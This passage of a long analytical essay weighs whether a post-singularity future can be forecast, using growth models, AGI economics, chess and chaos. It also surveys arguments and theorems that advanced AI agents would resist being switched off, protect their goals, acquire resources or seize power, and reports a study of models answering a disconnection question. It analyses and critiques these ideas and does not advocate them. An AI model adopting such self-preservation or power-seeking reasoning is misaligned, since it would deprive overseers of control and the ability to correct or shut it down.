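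Bostrom also thought that if several independent agents competed after the singularity, economic reasoning would make some of their behaviour predictable. However, he suspected that there might be only one such agent, in which case this argument would not apply.

### Hanson's growth modes

Economic history also allows predictions, though less secure ones. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) divided two million years of world output into periods, or modes, each with its own steady growth rate, and added the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode. The figures below come from his May 2000 revision.

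| Mode | Time to double | Began to dominate | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BC | unknown |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | about 140 times |

Hanson then asked what would happen if the next mode brought a similar speed-up. Dividing 6.3 years by each of the three past speed-ups gives doubling times of 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks. If the economy doubled every 2.1 weeks, it would grow more than ten-million-fold in a year.

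Hanson tested the method by fitting his model to data that stopped in 1900. It predicted that world output would grow 22-fold over the next hundred years, and output actually grew 37-fold. The model gave almost the same doubling time for industry as it did with the full data, but it estimated that industry would dominate in 2060 rather than 2020. Hanson concluded that the method estimated growth rates better than dates.

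Hanson's other estimates support that conclusion. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (June 1998), he used the supply and demand for investment to estimate that a change to fast growth was about a century and a half away. A few days later, he wrote in *Long-Run Growth Trends* that it might come within about fifty years, with a doubling time between one month and four years. In the final version of the longer paper (Hanson, 2000), he said only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days.

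Growth since then has not followed the model. Hanson's formula implies that output would be doubling about every twelve years by the point in 2020 when industry was to overtake the older mode. *Hyperbolic growth*, a blog post on the length of each doubling since the year 0, gives 15 years for the doubling that ended in 1975, 20 for the next, and more than 20 for the period since. There is also a dispute about whether growth is exponential. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) find in *Is Growth Additive?* that productivity tends to rise by a constant amount rather than a constant percentage.

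The early data are also poor. A commenter on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, who had modelled this history himself, doubted that elaborate mathematics gave more insight than informal argument. Hanson's evidence shows that the economy has shifted to much faster growth before, so it could happen again. But three past speed-ups are too few to show that it will, or that the economy would then double every two weeks.

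### Assuming one change and working out the rest

A forecaster can also assume that one technology arrives and use standard theory to work out what would follow. Hanson did this in *The Age of Em* (2016), which assumes that engineers learn to copy human brains into computers. If a copy of a skilled worker costs little to make, for example, supply and demand imply that competition between copies will push wages down towards the cost of running one. Readers can accept this reasoning even if they doubt that anyone will copy a brain.

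The economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, applies the method to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as knowing how to do every kind of useful work with computers. He assumes that a finite amount of computing power, or "compute", could replace a person in any job, and that the supply of compute grows without limit. He also assumes that doubling all inputs doubles output, and that under competition, workers and the owners of compute earn according to what they add to output.

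Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy or food, from supplementary work, which might include hospitality or crafts. The economy can keep growing with a fixed amount of supplementary work, but not unless it gets more and more bottleneck work or the value of that work rises without limit. He shows that computers eventually take on all bottleneck work. If people alone grew the food while computers did everything else, food production would stay the same as other output rose, and the shortage would hold back growth until computers grew food too.

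If all work is bottleneck work, the long-run result is

Y = A(Q + H)

where Y is output, Q is total compute, H is the compute needed to replace every human worker, and A is the output from one unit of compute. People and computers now add to output separately, so the economy can grow by adding compute alone.

If the compute needed to replace a bookkeeper for an hour could earn £30 elsewhere, no employer will pay her more than £30 an hour, and competition between employers stops her pay from falling below that. If compute then grows a thousandfold, she still earns £30 an hour in a much richer economy. Workers' share of all income falls to 1 per cent once there is 99 times as much compute as it would take to replace them all. Restrepo nevertheless finds that average wages would be higher than before AGI. He also finds that using AGI for science could keep growth exponential even with a shrinking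 population, but would not cause a singularity in the mathematical sense.

Restrepo says that some supplementary work may be left to people, and that much of today's work might turn out to be of this kind. Fortune (2026) overstated this result when it reported the paper as arguing that most human work won't be automated.

His assumption that compute grows without limit can't be literally true if a finite amount of matter can support only finite computing. This barely affects his conclusions, which only require compute to become large enough. He cites estimates of 10^21 operations a second for today's economy and up to 10^54 in the long run.

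### Are the limits too loose to matter?

A critic could accept all the physical limits but object that they leave open nearly everything people care about. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs at most 10^18 operations a second. Even if each operation erased a thousand bits, the Sun's output would support about 10^26 such brains. A future with no people and a future with a trillion trillion happy people would both be well within that limit.

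Nielsen conceded that the constraints he had described were "arguably not so interesting", and he was unsure whether anyone could say much about future social or political institutions. The constraints still refute the strong form of the unknowability claim, but they do little to refute the weak form.

Some physical limits affect how people or other minds could live together. A question takes more than four years to reach the nearest star, and the answer takes as long to come back, so no government on Earth could run a colony there from day to day. Armstrong and Sandberg add that, because the universe is expanding, a group fleeing at nearly the speed of light could permanently escape its pursuers. The colonisation prediction also survives this objection, since a universe full of probes is very different from an empty one. But it doesn't cover what the colonists would build or whether they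 would be happy.

### Do the economic models depend on today's institutions?

Restrepo's bookkeeper has an employer, a labour market and a legal right to her wages, none of which is certain to survive a singularity. *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo by Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), warns that owners of AGI companies might gain overwhelming political power. Workers might then no longer be paid what their work adds to output. Superhuman machines might also take control of the compute and have no obligation to pay anyone wages.

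The forecast about wages fails in those cases, but part of the model would still hold. A single ruler who wanted as much output as possible would divide compute between tasks in the same way as Restrepo's competitive market. Compute used for one task would still be unavailable for another, so even a superintelligence would have to choose between them. Max More's 1998 prediction of a gradual "Surge" rather than a singularity also depends only partly on institutions. He thought that a superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of slower organisations, but he also said that fast minds would still have to wait for the results of experiments, which would be true without any institutions.

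Thompson and colleagues raise two objections that don't depend on who is in charge. The economy might run short of materials, such as rare earths, that labour and computing can't easily replace. The supply of compute might also grow more slowly. Microprocessor performance improved by 52 per cent a year between 1994 and 2003, but by only 4 per cent a year between 2015 and 2018. Either problem could delay or prevent Restrepo's long-run results.

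### What if known physics is wrong?

Physicists have been wrong about limits on computing before. In the 1950s von Neumann guessed that every logical operation must release at least kT ln 2 of heat. Landauer showed that this minimum applies only when information is lost, so reversible operations are exempt. Corrections can also make a limit stricter. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* argues that gravity reduces Lloyd's figure by a factor of a thousand for parallel computing and a billion for serial computing.

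New physics threatens predictions about what is impossible more than predictions about what is possible. If someone invented a better engine, Armstrong and Sandberg's slower probes would still work. If someone found a way to travel faster than light, Bostrom would be wrong about the speed of the colonisation wave, but colonisation would be easier than he thought. The mathematical proofs are safer still, because new physics could not make a proof false, though it might allow a kind of computer to which the proof doesn't apply.

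### Yudkowsky's denial in 1998

Yudkowsky rejected nearly all predictions of this kind in his contribution to the 1998 debate. He argued that our expectations rest on evolution, the everyday laws of physics and the game theory of mortal beings, and wrote that "None of these principles survive." He thought a superintelligence could overrule evolution by force and would find everyday physics hopelessly wasteful. A basketball in flight, he wrote, uses septillions of computing elements to solve one simple equation, so a superintelligence would rebuild the matter as a computer and simulate the ball. As for game theory, he asked whether there would still be conflicting goals, limited resources, or more than one agent.

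His argument against everyday physics doesn't affect the deeper laws that Nielsen, Landauer and Lloyd relied on. A superintelligence might get rid of basketballs, but the computer that replaced them would still need energy and couldn't send signals faster than light. Yudkowsky's claim that superintelligence would turn ordinary matter into computers is also a prediction about the world after a singularity, and it depends on the same laws.

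Physical limits mean that the Sun could support an enormous but finite amount of computing, so any mind that wanted more would face scarcity.

His other two questions are harder to answer. Predictions based on natural selection require many copies that differ from one another, and a superintelligence might prevent such differences. Predictions based on competition require at least two agents with conflicting goals. If a single agent controlled everything, neither kind of prediction would apply, and the future would depend, within physical limits, on what that agent wanted.

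## The case that aims can be predicted even when actions cannot

Yudkowsky argues that people can often predict where a more capable mind's actions will lead, though he accepts that they can't predict the exact actions. He therefore rejects a premise of the unknowability claim, that nobody can foresee what happens after a singularity without foreseeing what superhuman minds will do. Arbital uses the term "Vingean uncertainty" for being unsure what a more capable agent will do but confident of the result it will reach.

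### The drive to the airport

In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines that he is visiting a distant city and a local friend offers to drive him to the airport. He doesn't know the neighbourhood, so he can't predict which way his friend will go at each junction, but he is confident that they will arrive at the airport. He would make the same prediction if his friend lived in another part of the city and took a different route.

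People often predict by working forward from the present one step at a time, as astronomers do with the planets. Yudkowsky can't predict his friend's route to the airport this way because he doesn't know the streets. He can still predict that they will get there, because he knows that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get him there, and knows the city. He doesn't need to know the city himself to know that his friend does.

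One reader of the post saw nothing strange in this and compared the driver to a thermostat. Someone who sets a thermostat to 20°C can predict the temperature of the room, but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. The temperature stays the same because the thermostat adjusts the heating as these conditions change. This good comparison makes Yudkowsky's point easier to accept, because people already make predictions of this kind about simple devices, so the method doesn't require special insight into superior minds.

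### The chess calculation

Chess allows a numerical comparison of the two kinds of uncertainty, both measured in bits. One bit is the uncertainty about one toss of a fair coin, and the uncertainty among n equally likely possibilities is log₂ n bits.

Suppose a club player faces a much stronger opponent who will make 40 moves. Each time, she can narrow the opponent's next move down to five that seem equally likely to her. Her uncertainty is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, per move and about 93 bits over all 40, which corresponds to roughly 9 × 10^27 possible sequences of moves.

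The Elo rating system, which is standard in chess, gives the stronger player's expected score as

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

where D is the difference between the two ratings. If the opponent's rating is 800 points higher, E is 1/1.01, or about 0.99. An expected score counts a draw as half a win, but for simplicity we can treat 0.99 as the chance that the opponent wins and 0.01 as the chance that the club player does. Her uncertainty about the result is then

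−0.99 log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 log₂ 0.01 ≈ 0.08 bits

These figures depend on the simplifications, but the moves remain much harder to predict than the result under other assumptions. If the opponent wins 98 per cent of such games and draws the rest, the uncertainty about the result is 0.14 bits. If the club player gives one move an 80 per cent chance at each turn and divides the rest equally among the other four, her uncertainty about the moves falls to 45 bits. The result also becomes easier to predict as the opponent gets stronger. Again ignoring draws, the uncertainty about it is 1 bit when the players are equal, 0.44 bits when the opponent is rated 400 points higher, and 0.08 bits when the gap is 800 points.

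So "I cannot predict its moves" does not imply "I can predict nothing". The first is true in this game, but the club player can still predict the result. That knowledge removes less than one bit of uncertainty, but it is all she would need to know to bet on the game.

An observer's probabilities for Deep Blue's individual moves don't explain her confidence that it will beat her. Arbital shows this with an imaginary chess player called RandomBlue, which picks each move at random according to the probabilities she would give to Deep Blue's moves in the same position. She therefore assigns the same probabilities to both players' moves in any position, yet she expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move she thought unlikely, she becomes more pessimistic because it has probably found something she missed, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

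With unlimited computing power, the observer could work out what Deep Blue would do in every position and so predict the result. Without it, she has to rely on knowing that Deep Blue chooses its moves in order to win. This also answers another reader of Yudkowsky's post, who pointed out that a pinball's path is unpredictable too, although everyone knows the ball will end up in the hole at the bottom. Someone could predict the ball's fall from the chances at each bounce, but to predict a champion's win from the chances of each move, they would also need to know what the champion is trying to do.

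### What chess provides and the world may not

The method needs a known goal, known rules and evidence of competence. Chess meets these requirements because both players want to win, the rules define every legal move, and ratings from past games measure each player's skill.

Nobody can collect a record of a superintelligence's past successes before it exists. It would by definition be more competent than people, but it could still fail at an impossible task. If two superintelligences had opposing goals, we couldn't predict the winner just from knowing that both were far more capable than us, because they might be as evenly matched as two chess champions with the same rating.

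Prediction is also harder when the rules aren't known. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls an agent cognitively uncontainable when people can't hold all its possible strategies in their minds or make sharp predictions about what it can and can't do. A novice can't imagine everything a chess program might do on the board, but he knows that it won't reach out and knock the board over. The program is therefore uncontainable only within the game. In noughts and crosses, a person who knows the basic strategy can draw against even a perfect player, but not reliably if that player is a machine that can act outside the game. Yudkowsky imagines one that turns its transistors into a radio, gets onto the internet and pays a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent.

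He calls an agent strongly uncontainable if it can use facts we don't know to form plans we wouldn't recognise as good. People in the eleventh century could have understood cooling a house with river water, but they would not have known from a sketch why an air conditioner should work. If they had known that its maker was competent and wanted a cool house, they could still have predicted that the house would be cool. Strong uncontainability therefore hinders predictions about methods more than predictions about goals.

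Side effects are hard to foresee when we can predict an agent's aim but not its actions. An eleventh-century observer who knew that an air conditioner was meant to cool a room could not have predicted that it would need a power station. A club chess player facing a much stronger opponent expects to lose but doesn't know which pieces will be left on the board. If a superintelligence wanted only to calculate the digits of pi, we could predict that it would calculate a great many, but not what would happen to people, which would depend on the means it used.

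### Where knowledge of a goal could come from

Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that we can infer almost nothing about an agent's aims from its intelligence alone. His "orthogonality thesis" is that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, so a superintelligence might care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay. He still thinks there are at least three ways to predict what a superintelligence would try to do.

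We might predict a superintelligence's aims in three ways. First, we could look at its design. If engineers can give an agent a goal that it will keep, we can predict that it will pursue that goal, perhaps even before the agent exists, from who will build it and what they want. Second, we could look at what it inherits. A superintelligence that began as a detailed copy of a human brain might keep some of that person's motives, although the copying or later improvements could corrupt them. Third, we could look for means that would be useful whatever the agent's final goal was.

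Bostrom had already relied on design in the 1998 debate, where he proposed what he called the track hypothesis. He argued that because people will create the first superintelligence, or become it, its values will probably be ones that influential people hold at the time. It will also have the technology to reshape the world to fit those values. Each plausible set of values has a state of the world that best satisfies it, and Bostrom predicted that the world would probably settle into one of these states, like a train following its track to the end. The superintelligence would gradually turn matter in the region of space it had colonised into the form that contained the most of whatever it valued.

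This would reduce an enormous range of futures to a fairly short list. Bostrom admitted that people might still know little about any future on it. Even if we knew that a superintelligence wanted as much pleasure as possible, we might struggle to work out how to arrange matter to produce it. We also wouldn't know what such intense pleasure felt like, so we could, in a sense, predict the future without being able to imagine it.

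The track hypothesis assumes that one set of values comes to dominate and then lasts (lock-in). If several agents with different values shared power, the result might be a compromise that none of them would have chosen. The hypothesis also assumes that the designers succeed in giving the AI the values they intend. In 1998 Bostrom thought that a superintelligence would get unintended values only if somebody made a serious mistake, but in the 2012 paper he wrote that it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, than one with human-like values. If that is right, the designers' values are a poor basis for predicting what the agent will want.

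### Means that serve many ends

People might be able to predict some of a superintelligence's behaviour without knowing its final goal. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone counteracts them. Among other things, such systems would tend to improve themselves, protect their goals from change, avoid being harmed and acquire resources. Bostrom thought the word "drive" was misleading because it suggests an urge like hunger, whereas most people have good reasons to file a tax return without having a drive to do so.

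In Bostrom's own version, the instrumental convergence thesis, agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same means. He discusses five such means and reasons an agent might not pursue them.

| Means | Why it would help | When it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | An agent that still exists can keep working towards its goal | A program with many copies may not need any particular one |
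| Keeping the same final goals | A future self with different goals would pursue something else | Changing its goals might make other agents trust it |
| Greater intelligence | It leads to better decisions | The agent may have reliable expert advice already |
| Better technology | It produces more from the same materials | Developing it may cost more than it is worth |
| More resources | Matter and energy can serve almost any goal | Rivals may already have taken them |

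Even a modest goal could lead an agent to acquire resources without limit. Suppose a machine is designed to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check that there really are 32, and then to check again. Each check would add less certainty than the one before, but if the machine had no better use for the resources and acquiring them had no downside, it would have no reason to stop.

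If the thesis is true, it helps us predict side effects. A machine that wanted only digits of pi would have reasons to take materials that people need, even though its goal has nothing to do with people. Bostrom claims only that we can predict which means an agent will pursue, "not the specific actions" it will take. A superintelligence might get energy by a method nobody has thought of, perhaps using undiscovered physics.

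### A theorem about keeping options open

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) points out that Omohundro and Bostrom said little explicitly about power. Later researchers made it central to the debate. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), Turner, Smith and colleagues tried to replace the informal argument with a proof.

In their model, an environment is a finite set of states, and actions take the agent from one state to another. A reward function gives each state a number that represents how good it is by the standard of some goal. An optimal policy is a way of choosing actions that earns as much reward as possible. They define the power of a state s as

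POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward for being in the state now, and V(s) is the most reward the agent can expect from that point on, including R(s). The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and the average is over many different reward functions. Power therefore measures how well an agent could do from a given state, on average, across a range of possible goals. If every reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state forever has a power of 1/2. An agent that can choose the better of two states and stay there has a power of 2/3, because the larger of two such numbers is 2/3 on average.

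A simple case shows how the main theorem works. Suppose an agent can end up either permanently switched off or in one of three rooms, and it cares only about its average reward in the long run. Any four different rewards can be assigned to these four final states in 24 ways. Being switched off gets the highest reward in six of them. In the other 18, an optimal agent avoids being switched off because the highest reward is in a room, which it can reach only by staying on, and not because it values survival for its own sake.

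The theorem extends this reasoning to environments with a suitable symmetry, in which one set of outcomes contains a copy of another. Leaving aside ties, for any reward function, at least half of the ways of rearranging its rewards favour the larger set. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raised this minimum to three-quarters for one of the original examples. In the video game Pac-Man, dying immediately leads to a single final state, while staying alive leaves thousands open. The later paper suggests that dying immediately might be the best choice for only one in a million reward functions.

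The proof has several limits, most of which Turner and colleagues acknowledge. It applies to optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe, but real AI systems are rarely optimal and usually see only part of their surroundings. It also concerns where an agent tends to end up, not necessarily the route it takes. Gaining power can be an unnecessary detour for most goals.

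The result depends little on perfect optimality. An agent that picks at random among all the outcomes that are good enough would still choose to be switched off only a quarter of the time, averaged over the 24 ways of assigning rewards. A more serious limit is that the theorem gives every rearrangement of the rewards equal weight. Engineers don't choose goals at random, and the goals they produce may be among the exceptions.

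### Gallow and Thorstad on what remains unproved

Gallow argues in *Instrumental Divergence* that the informal case confuses the claim that money, technology or power would be useful to an agent that had them with the claim that the agent would be rational to pursue them. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve his aims, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. If a superintelligence wanted only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to improve its own mind or collect resources would delay the milk.

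A defender of Bostrom might answer that resources would cost a superintelligence very little. Gallow replies that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so this answer assumes something about what the superintelligence wants. We aren't entitled to assume that if an intelligent agent could have any goal. His reply is strong against claims about every possible goal, but weaker if we already know something about the agent's goal, such as that the agent doesn't mind a short delay.

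Gallow then asks how a superintelligence would choose if its desires were a random sample from all possible desires. He assumes that we have no reason to expect it to prefer one possible world to another, and that knowing how much it likes one world would not help us predict how much it likes any other. In a single choice between two options, both options are then equally likely to be rational. For example, a superintelligence choosing between being switched off and staying on, with no later choices to consider, would be equally likely to prefer either.

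When an agent whose desires we don't know has three or more options, it is more likely to favour those that leave less to chance. Gallow scores each option by squaring the probability of each possible outcome, adding the squares and taking the square root. An option with a certain outcome scores 1, and one with four equally likely outcomes scores 1/2. If our uncertainty about the agent's desires follows a bell curve, an option with a higher score is more likely to be the agent's favourite. But the effect can be small, as in one example where three options have about a 38, 33 and 29 per cent chance of being the favourite. The bias also need not favour survival, since a disruptive agent might leave more to chance by staying alive than by destroying itself.

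These results require that the agent can care about how it reaches an outcome as well as the outcome itself. For example, a machine calculating pi might object to pausing to gather resources, even if it would end up with more digits. Gallow thinks earlier proofs, including the one by Turner and colleagues, wrongly leave out such preferences. For decisions made in several stages, he finds a bias towards choices that leave more choices for later and a bias towards keeping the same desires. He finds no general bias towards survival, greater intelligence, technology or resources. He concludes that instrumental rationality gives at best weak support to Bostrom's view that superintelligence would probably lead to an existential catastrophe.

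The disagreement with Turner and colleagues is smaller than it looks, because both sides find that agents tend to keep their options open. A defender of convergence can also object that a general model of choices leaves out what makes resources special. Energy is useful because an agent can later turn it into many things, so a model has to include those later uses to show whether most agents would want energy. The defender still has to provide such a model and show that the bias is large.

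Thorstad (2024) argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that leading power-seeking theorems face five challenges as evidence that AI may soon pose an existential risk by acquiring power and disempowering humanity. The theorem by Turner and colleagues leaves a large gap between keeping options open and disempowering humanity. An agent that avoids being switched off has kept its own options open, but it may not have taken any from people. Turner and colleagues write that they do not yet formally understand when, or even whether, power-seeking agents tend to disempower others. The forecast that most agents would keep some options open is therefore much better supported than the forecast that they would take control of the world.

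### Do more capable models act more coherently?

Predicting an agent by its goal works only if it pursues that goal fairly consistently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether current AI models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by behaving erratically. They divided a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is consistent error, like that of an archer whose arrows all land to the left of the target. Variance is the scatter between attempts. "Error-incoherence" is variance divided by total error, so it is 0 if all the error comes from bias and 1 if it all comes from variance.

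The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The largest Qwen3 model has 32 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The researchers usually gave each model each question at least 30 times. On every kind of task, errors became less coherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions.

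Harder questions also lead to longer reasoning, which might explain this result. To check, the researchers compared attempts at the same question, splitting them at the median length. The longer attempts were substantially more incoherent, although both groups were about equally accurate. On one safety question about being disconnected, Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different response nearly every time. This is at least some evidence against assuming that today's models have a settled aim of staying on.

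The results for larger models were mixed. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made more coherent errors on easy questions and less coherent errors on the hardest ones, although the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues separately trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Making these models larger reduced bias much faster than variance. The models seemed to learn the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

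Greater error-incoherence doesn't mean that a model is less likely to reach its goal. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.30, while a larger one has 0.05 and 0.15. Error-incoherence, the share of total error due to variance, rises from 50 to 75 per cent, but variance halves and total error falls from 0.60 to 0.20. The larger model's successes are easier to predict, and only its failures are relatively more random. Similarly, if a chess program lost one game in a hundred for no consistent reason, we could still safely predict that it would win its next game.

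The findings matter more for predictions about AI systems with the wrong goals. Hägele and colleagues think that failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of an unwanted goal. One of their reasons is that systems that consistently optimise a fixed goal are extremely rare among all possible systems of the same general kind as language models. This argument has the same weakness as counting reward functions. Systems that play chess well are also rare among all possible systems, but engineers build them by training them to play well.

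Averaging repeated attempts might also correct erratic behaviour. Hägele and colleagues asked o4-mini a set of science questions 320 times each and averaged its answers in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. If a model had a squared bias of 0.1 and a variance of 0.3, averaging ten attempts would reduce its error-incoherence from 75 per cent to about 23 per cent. Averaging is easy with exam questions but often impossible in the world, where an agent can't undo an action and try again.

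These models all date from 2025, so they are weak evidence about later ones and weaker evidence about superintelligence. The tasks also had clear right answers, and Hägele and colleagues believe that the models' training rewarded roughly what its designers intended. They worry that if training rewarded the wrong thing, consistent error would come to dominate as models became more capable. People could then expect such a system to reach its goal, but they would first have to find out what goal it had learned.

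## The case that new knowledge, not superior minds, sets the limit

Vinge thought the future would become unpredictable to us once minds more capable than ours appeared. The philosopher Karl Popper and the physicist David Deutsch argue that much of it is already unpredictable, because it depends on knowledge that nobody has yet. If they are right, people in 1900 faced the same obstacle as people just before a singularity, and superhuman minds would make prediction harder but wouldn't introduce a new kind of problem. Chaos, the rapid growth of small errors, also limits what both human and superhuman minds can predict.

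### Popper's argument

In *The Poverty of Historicism*, Popper attacked the belief that history follows laws towards a fixed end, so that social scientists can discover the laws and foretell the next stage. He first published the work as articles in 1944 and 1945, and thought they had shown historicism to be a poor method without refuting it. In the preface to the 1957 book, he claimed to have refuted it since then "for strictly logical reasons". *Can we predict the future course of history?*, an essay on the book, sets out the core of the argument:

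1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore, nobody can predict the future course of history.

Few people would dispute that knowledge influences history. A historian in 1930 would have needed to know about nuclear fission, which chemists discovered in 1938, to predict how the next war with Japan would end. Popper's argument depends mainly on the claim that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge, as he said and as a critical essay in Mises Wire assumes. His short defence is that we can't anticipate today what we will know only tomorrow. For example, a chemist who could state tomorrow's discovery today would already have made it.

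Popper thought this reasoning was sound but admitted it was not a proof. In a longer proof published elsewhere, he aimed to show that no scientific predictor, whether a human scientist or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. Any attempt gives the answer only after the result has arrived. He applied the same reasoning to a society of predictors that exchange findings. A superintelligence therefore could not foresee its own discoveries, just as we can't foresee ours.

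Popper's proof allows one predictor to foresee another's discoveries. A teacher who knows Pythagoras's theorem can predict what her pupils will find when they measure right-angled triangles. In the same way, a superintelligence might predict much of what human scientists were about to discover. People living before a singularity can't predict the discoveries made after it in this way, but Popper's argument would apply to them even if the later discoverers were no cleverer than they are.

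The argument also allows forecasts that would come true whatever a discovery turned out to be, and rules out only those that depend on its content. Suppose a laboratory is about to read the genetic sequence of a new virus. The director can't say what the sequence is, but she can predict that her staff will have it by Friday and publish it. She can't predict which drug the hospital will order if that choice depends on the sequence.

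Popper accepted this. He thought social scientists could still make conditional predictions and use them to test their theories. An example is the prediction that, under certain conditions, a legal limit on rents will lead to a shortage of flats. He also thought theories could rule out some events without predicting which one will happen. His argument therefore does not affect the physical limits on computing and travel, and it does not support the strong form of the unknowability claim.

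### Prediction and prophecy

Deutsch makes a related distinction between prediction and prophecy in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). A prediction follows from a good explanation we already have, as when astronomers use the theory of gravity to calculate the date of an eclipse. A prophecy is a claim about what nobody can know yet. The Times Higher Education review of the book traces prophecy to the inability to imagine future knowledge. One of Deutsch's examples is the physicist Albert Michelson, who declared in 1894 that physicists had already discovered the more important fundamental laws. Quantum theory and relativity followed within little more than a decade. Deutsch thinks people can eventually understand whatever any mind can, so he doesn't blame such mistakes on the limits of human minds.

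Nielsen argued in 1998 that a useful forecast about superhuman machines need only be probable. Deutsch disagrees, because he thinks no good explanation can predict "the outcome, or the probability of an outcome" when new knowledge will significantly affect what happens. People in 1900 had never thought of the internet, so they didn't consider it improbable. Deutsch's view conflicts with Bayesianism. In *Against Bayesianism*, an interview with Deutsch, Walker describes Bayesianism as the doctrine that it is always rational to represent beliefs as probabilities.

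Hanson's growth model is a difficult case for Deutsch. Using data that stopped in 1900, it underestimated twentieth-century growth but did far better than a guess. New knowledge drove much of that growth, yet the model contained no information about what people would discover. Deutsch could reply that the model's partial success was luck, since nothing in it explained why the trend should continue, and one case isn't enough to tell whether he would be right.

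Followers of Popper disagree about how far to take the point. The blog post *Can We Predict Human Behaviour?* proposes judging the policies of Javier Milei, the president of Argentina, by waiting four years and comparing the results with those expected, as Popper recommended. Brett Hall, whom the blogger was debating, doesn't think anyone can have expectations about the results in such a case. If Hall is right, Popper's own method of learning from social reforms doesn't work, because it requires comparing the outcome with an expectation. This is a good reason to prefer Popper's more limited conclusion.

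Deutsch also claims that prophecy is biased towards pessimism, because people who imagine the future have less knowledge than those who will live in it. This is hard to reconcile with his main argument that we can't know what people will discover. They might discover new weapons, so we can't be sure that their discoveries will make the future better than we expect.

### Pinball and the limits of measurement

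Even when nobody discovers anything new, some physical systems are unpredictable because they are chaotic. A small error in measuring such a system grows exponentially. If the initial error is δ, the error after time t is roughly δe^(λt), where λ is a constant, known as the Lyapunov exponent, that measures how fast errors grow. A forecast becomes useless when the error reaches some size Δ, which happens after

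T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

The prediction horizon T depends on the logarithm of δ, so a huge improvement in measurement extends T only modestly.

Heninger (2023) works out an example in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, a page published by the research group AI Impacts. A ball bounces without friction between three round disks, each with a radius R of 2 centimetres and at least L = 5 centimetres from the others. Two possible paths reach a disk side by side, a tiny distance d apart. Because the disk is curved, the paths meet its surface at angles that differ by at least d/R, and the bounce doubles this difference. When the paths reach the next disk, they are at least 2Ld/R apart, which is five times the original distance.

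So the error grows at least fivefold with every bounce, and λ is ln 5, or about 1.61 per bounce. Suppose a player can place the ball to within the width of an atom, about 10^−10 metres. After 12 bounces, the error has grown by a factor of 5^12, to 2.4 centimetres. That is more than the radius of a disk, so one path might hit the centre of a disk while the other missed it.

A player who can place the ball only to within a tenth of a millimetre can predict about three bounces. Atomic precision is a million times better, but it adds only

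ln(1,000,000)/ln 5 ≈ 8.6

bounces. Another millionfold improvement would add the same number again.

Heninger says that Heisenberg's uncertainty principle rules out anything better than atomic precision, because fixing the ball's position more exactly makes its velocity less certain. But the principle allows much finer precision than that. For an 80-gram ball moving at a metre a second, a rough calculation puts the limit at about 10^−17 metres, which would make around 22 bounces predictable instead of 12. In practice, the constant jiggling of atoms in the ball and disks would spoil the forecast earlier. Either way, more intelligence can't remove the limit, since the geometry is already simple enough to solve with a ruler and compass.

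In 1814, the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew all the forces in nature and the position of everything, and so could predict the future with certainty. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) argues that approximate measurements of a chaotic system don't give even approximate knowledge of its distant future. A superintelligence with unlimited computing power would still have to measure the world with instruments. It might predict such a system further ahead than we can, but measurement error would soon limit it too.

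The averages of a chaotic system are usually predictable. Nobody can say whether it will rain in London on a given day next year, but we can estimate roughly how many wet days to expect from past records. Heninger and Johnson point out that in some chaotic systems the averages also change unpredictably. They think it likely that chaos in the brain makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable even to a superintelligence, though they admit that researchers haven't settled how much small-scale chaos affects the brain as a whole.

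Heninger concludes that chaos also limits skill. A commenter in *you can't predict a game of pinball*, a LessWrong discussion of his page, objects that the calculation includes no player, so it can't show how well anyone could play. The objection is right about the calculation, and Heninger himself observes that professionals do well by catching the ball with the flippers and keeping it away from the chaotic parts of the table. A commenter in *superintelligence is not omniscience*, another LessWrong discussion, adds that people cope with the weather largely by preparing for whatever comes. *chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects more broadly that the same argument would show that humans can't carry out plans either.

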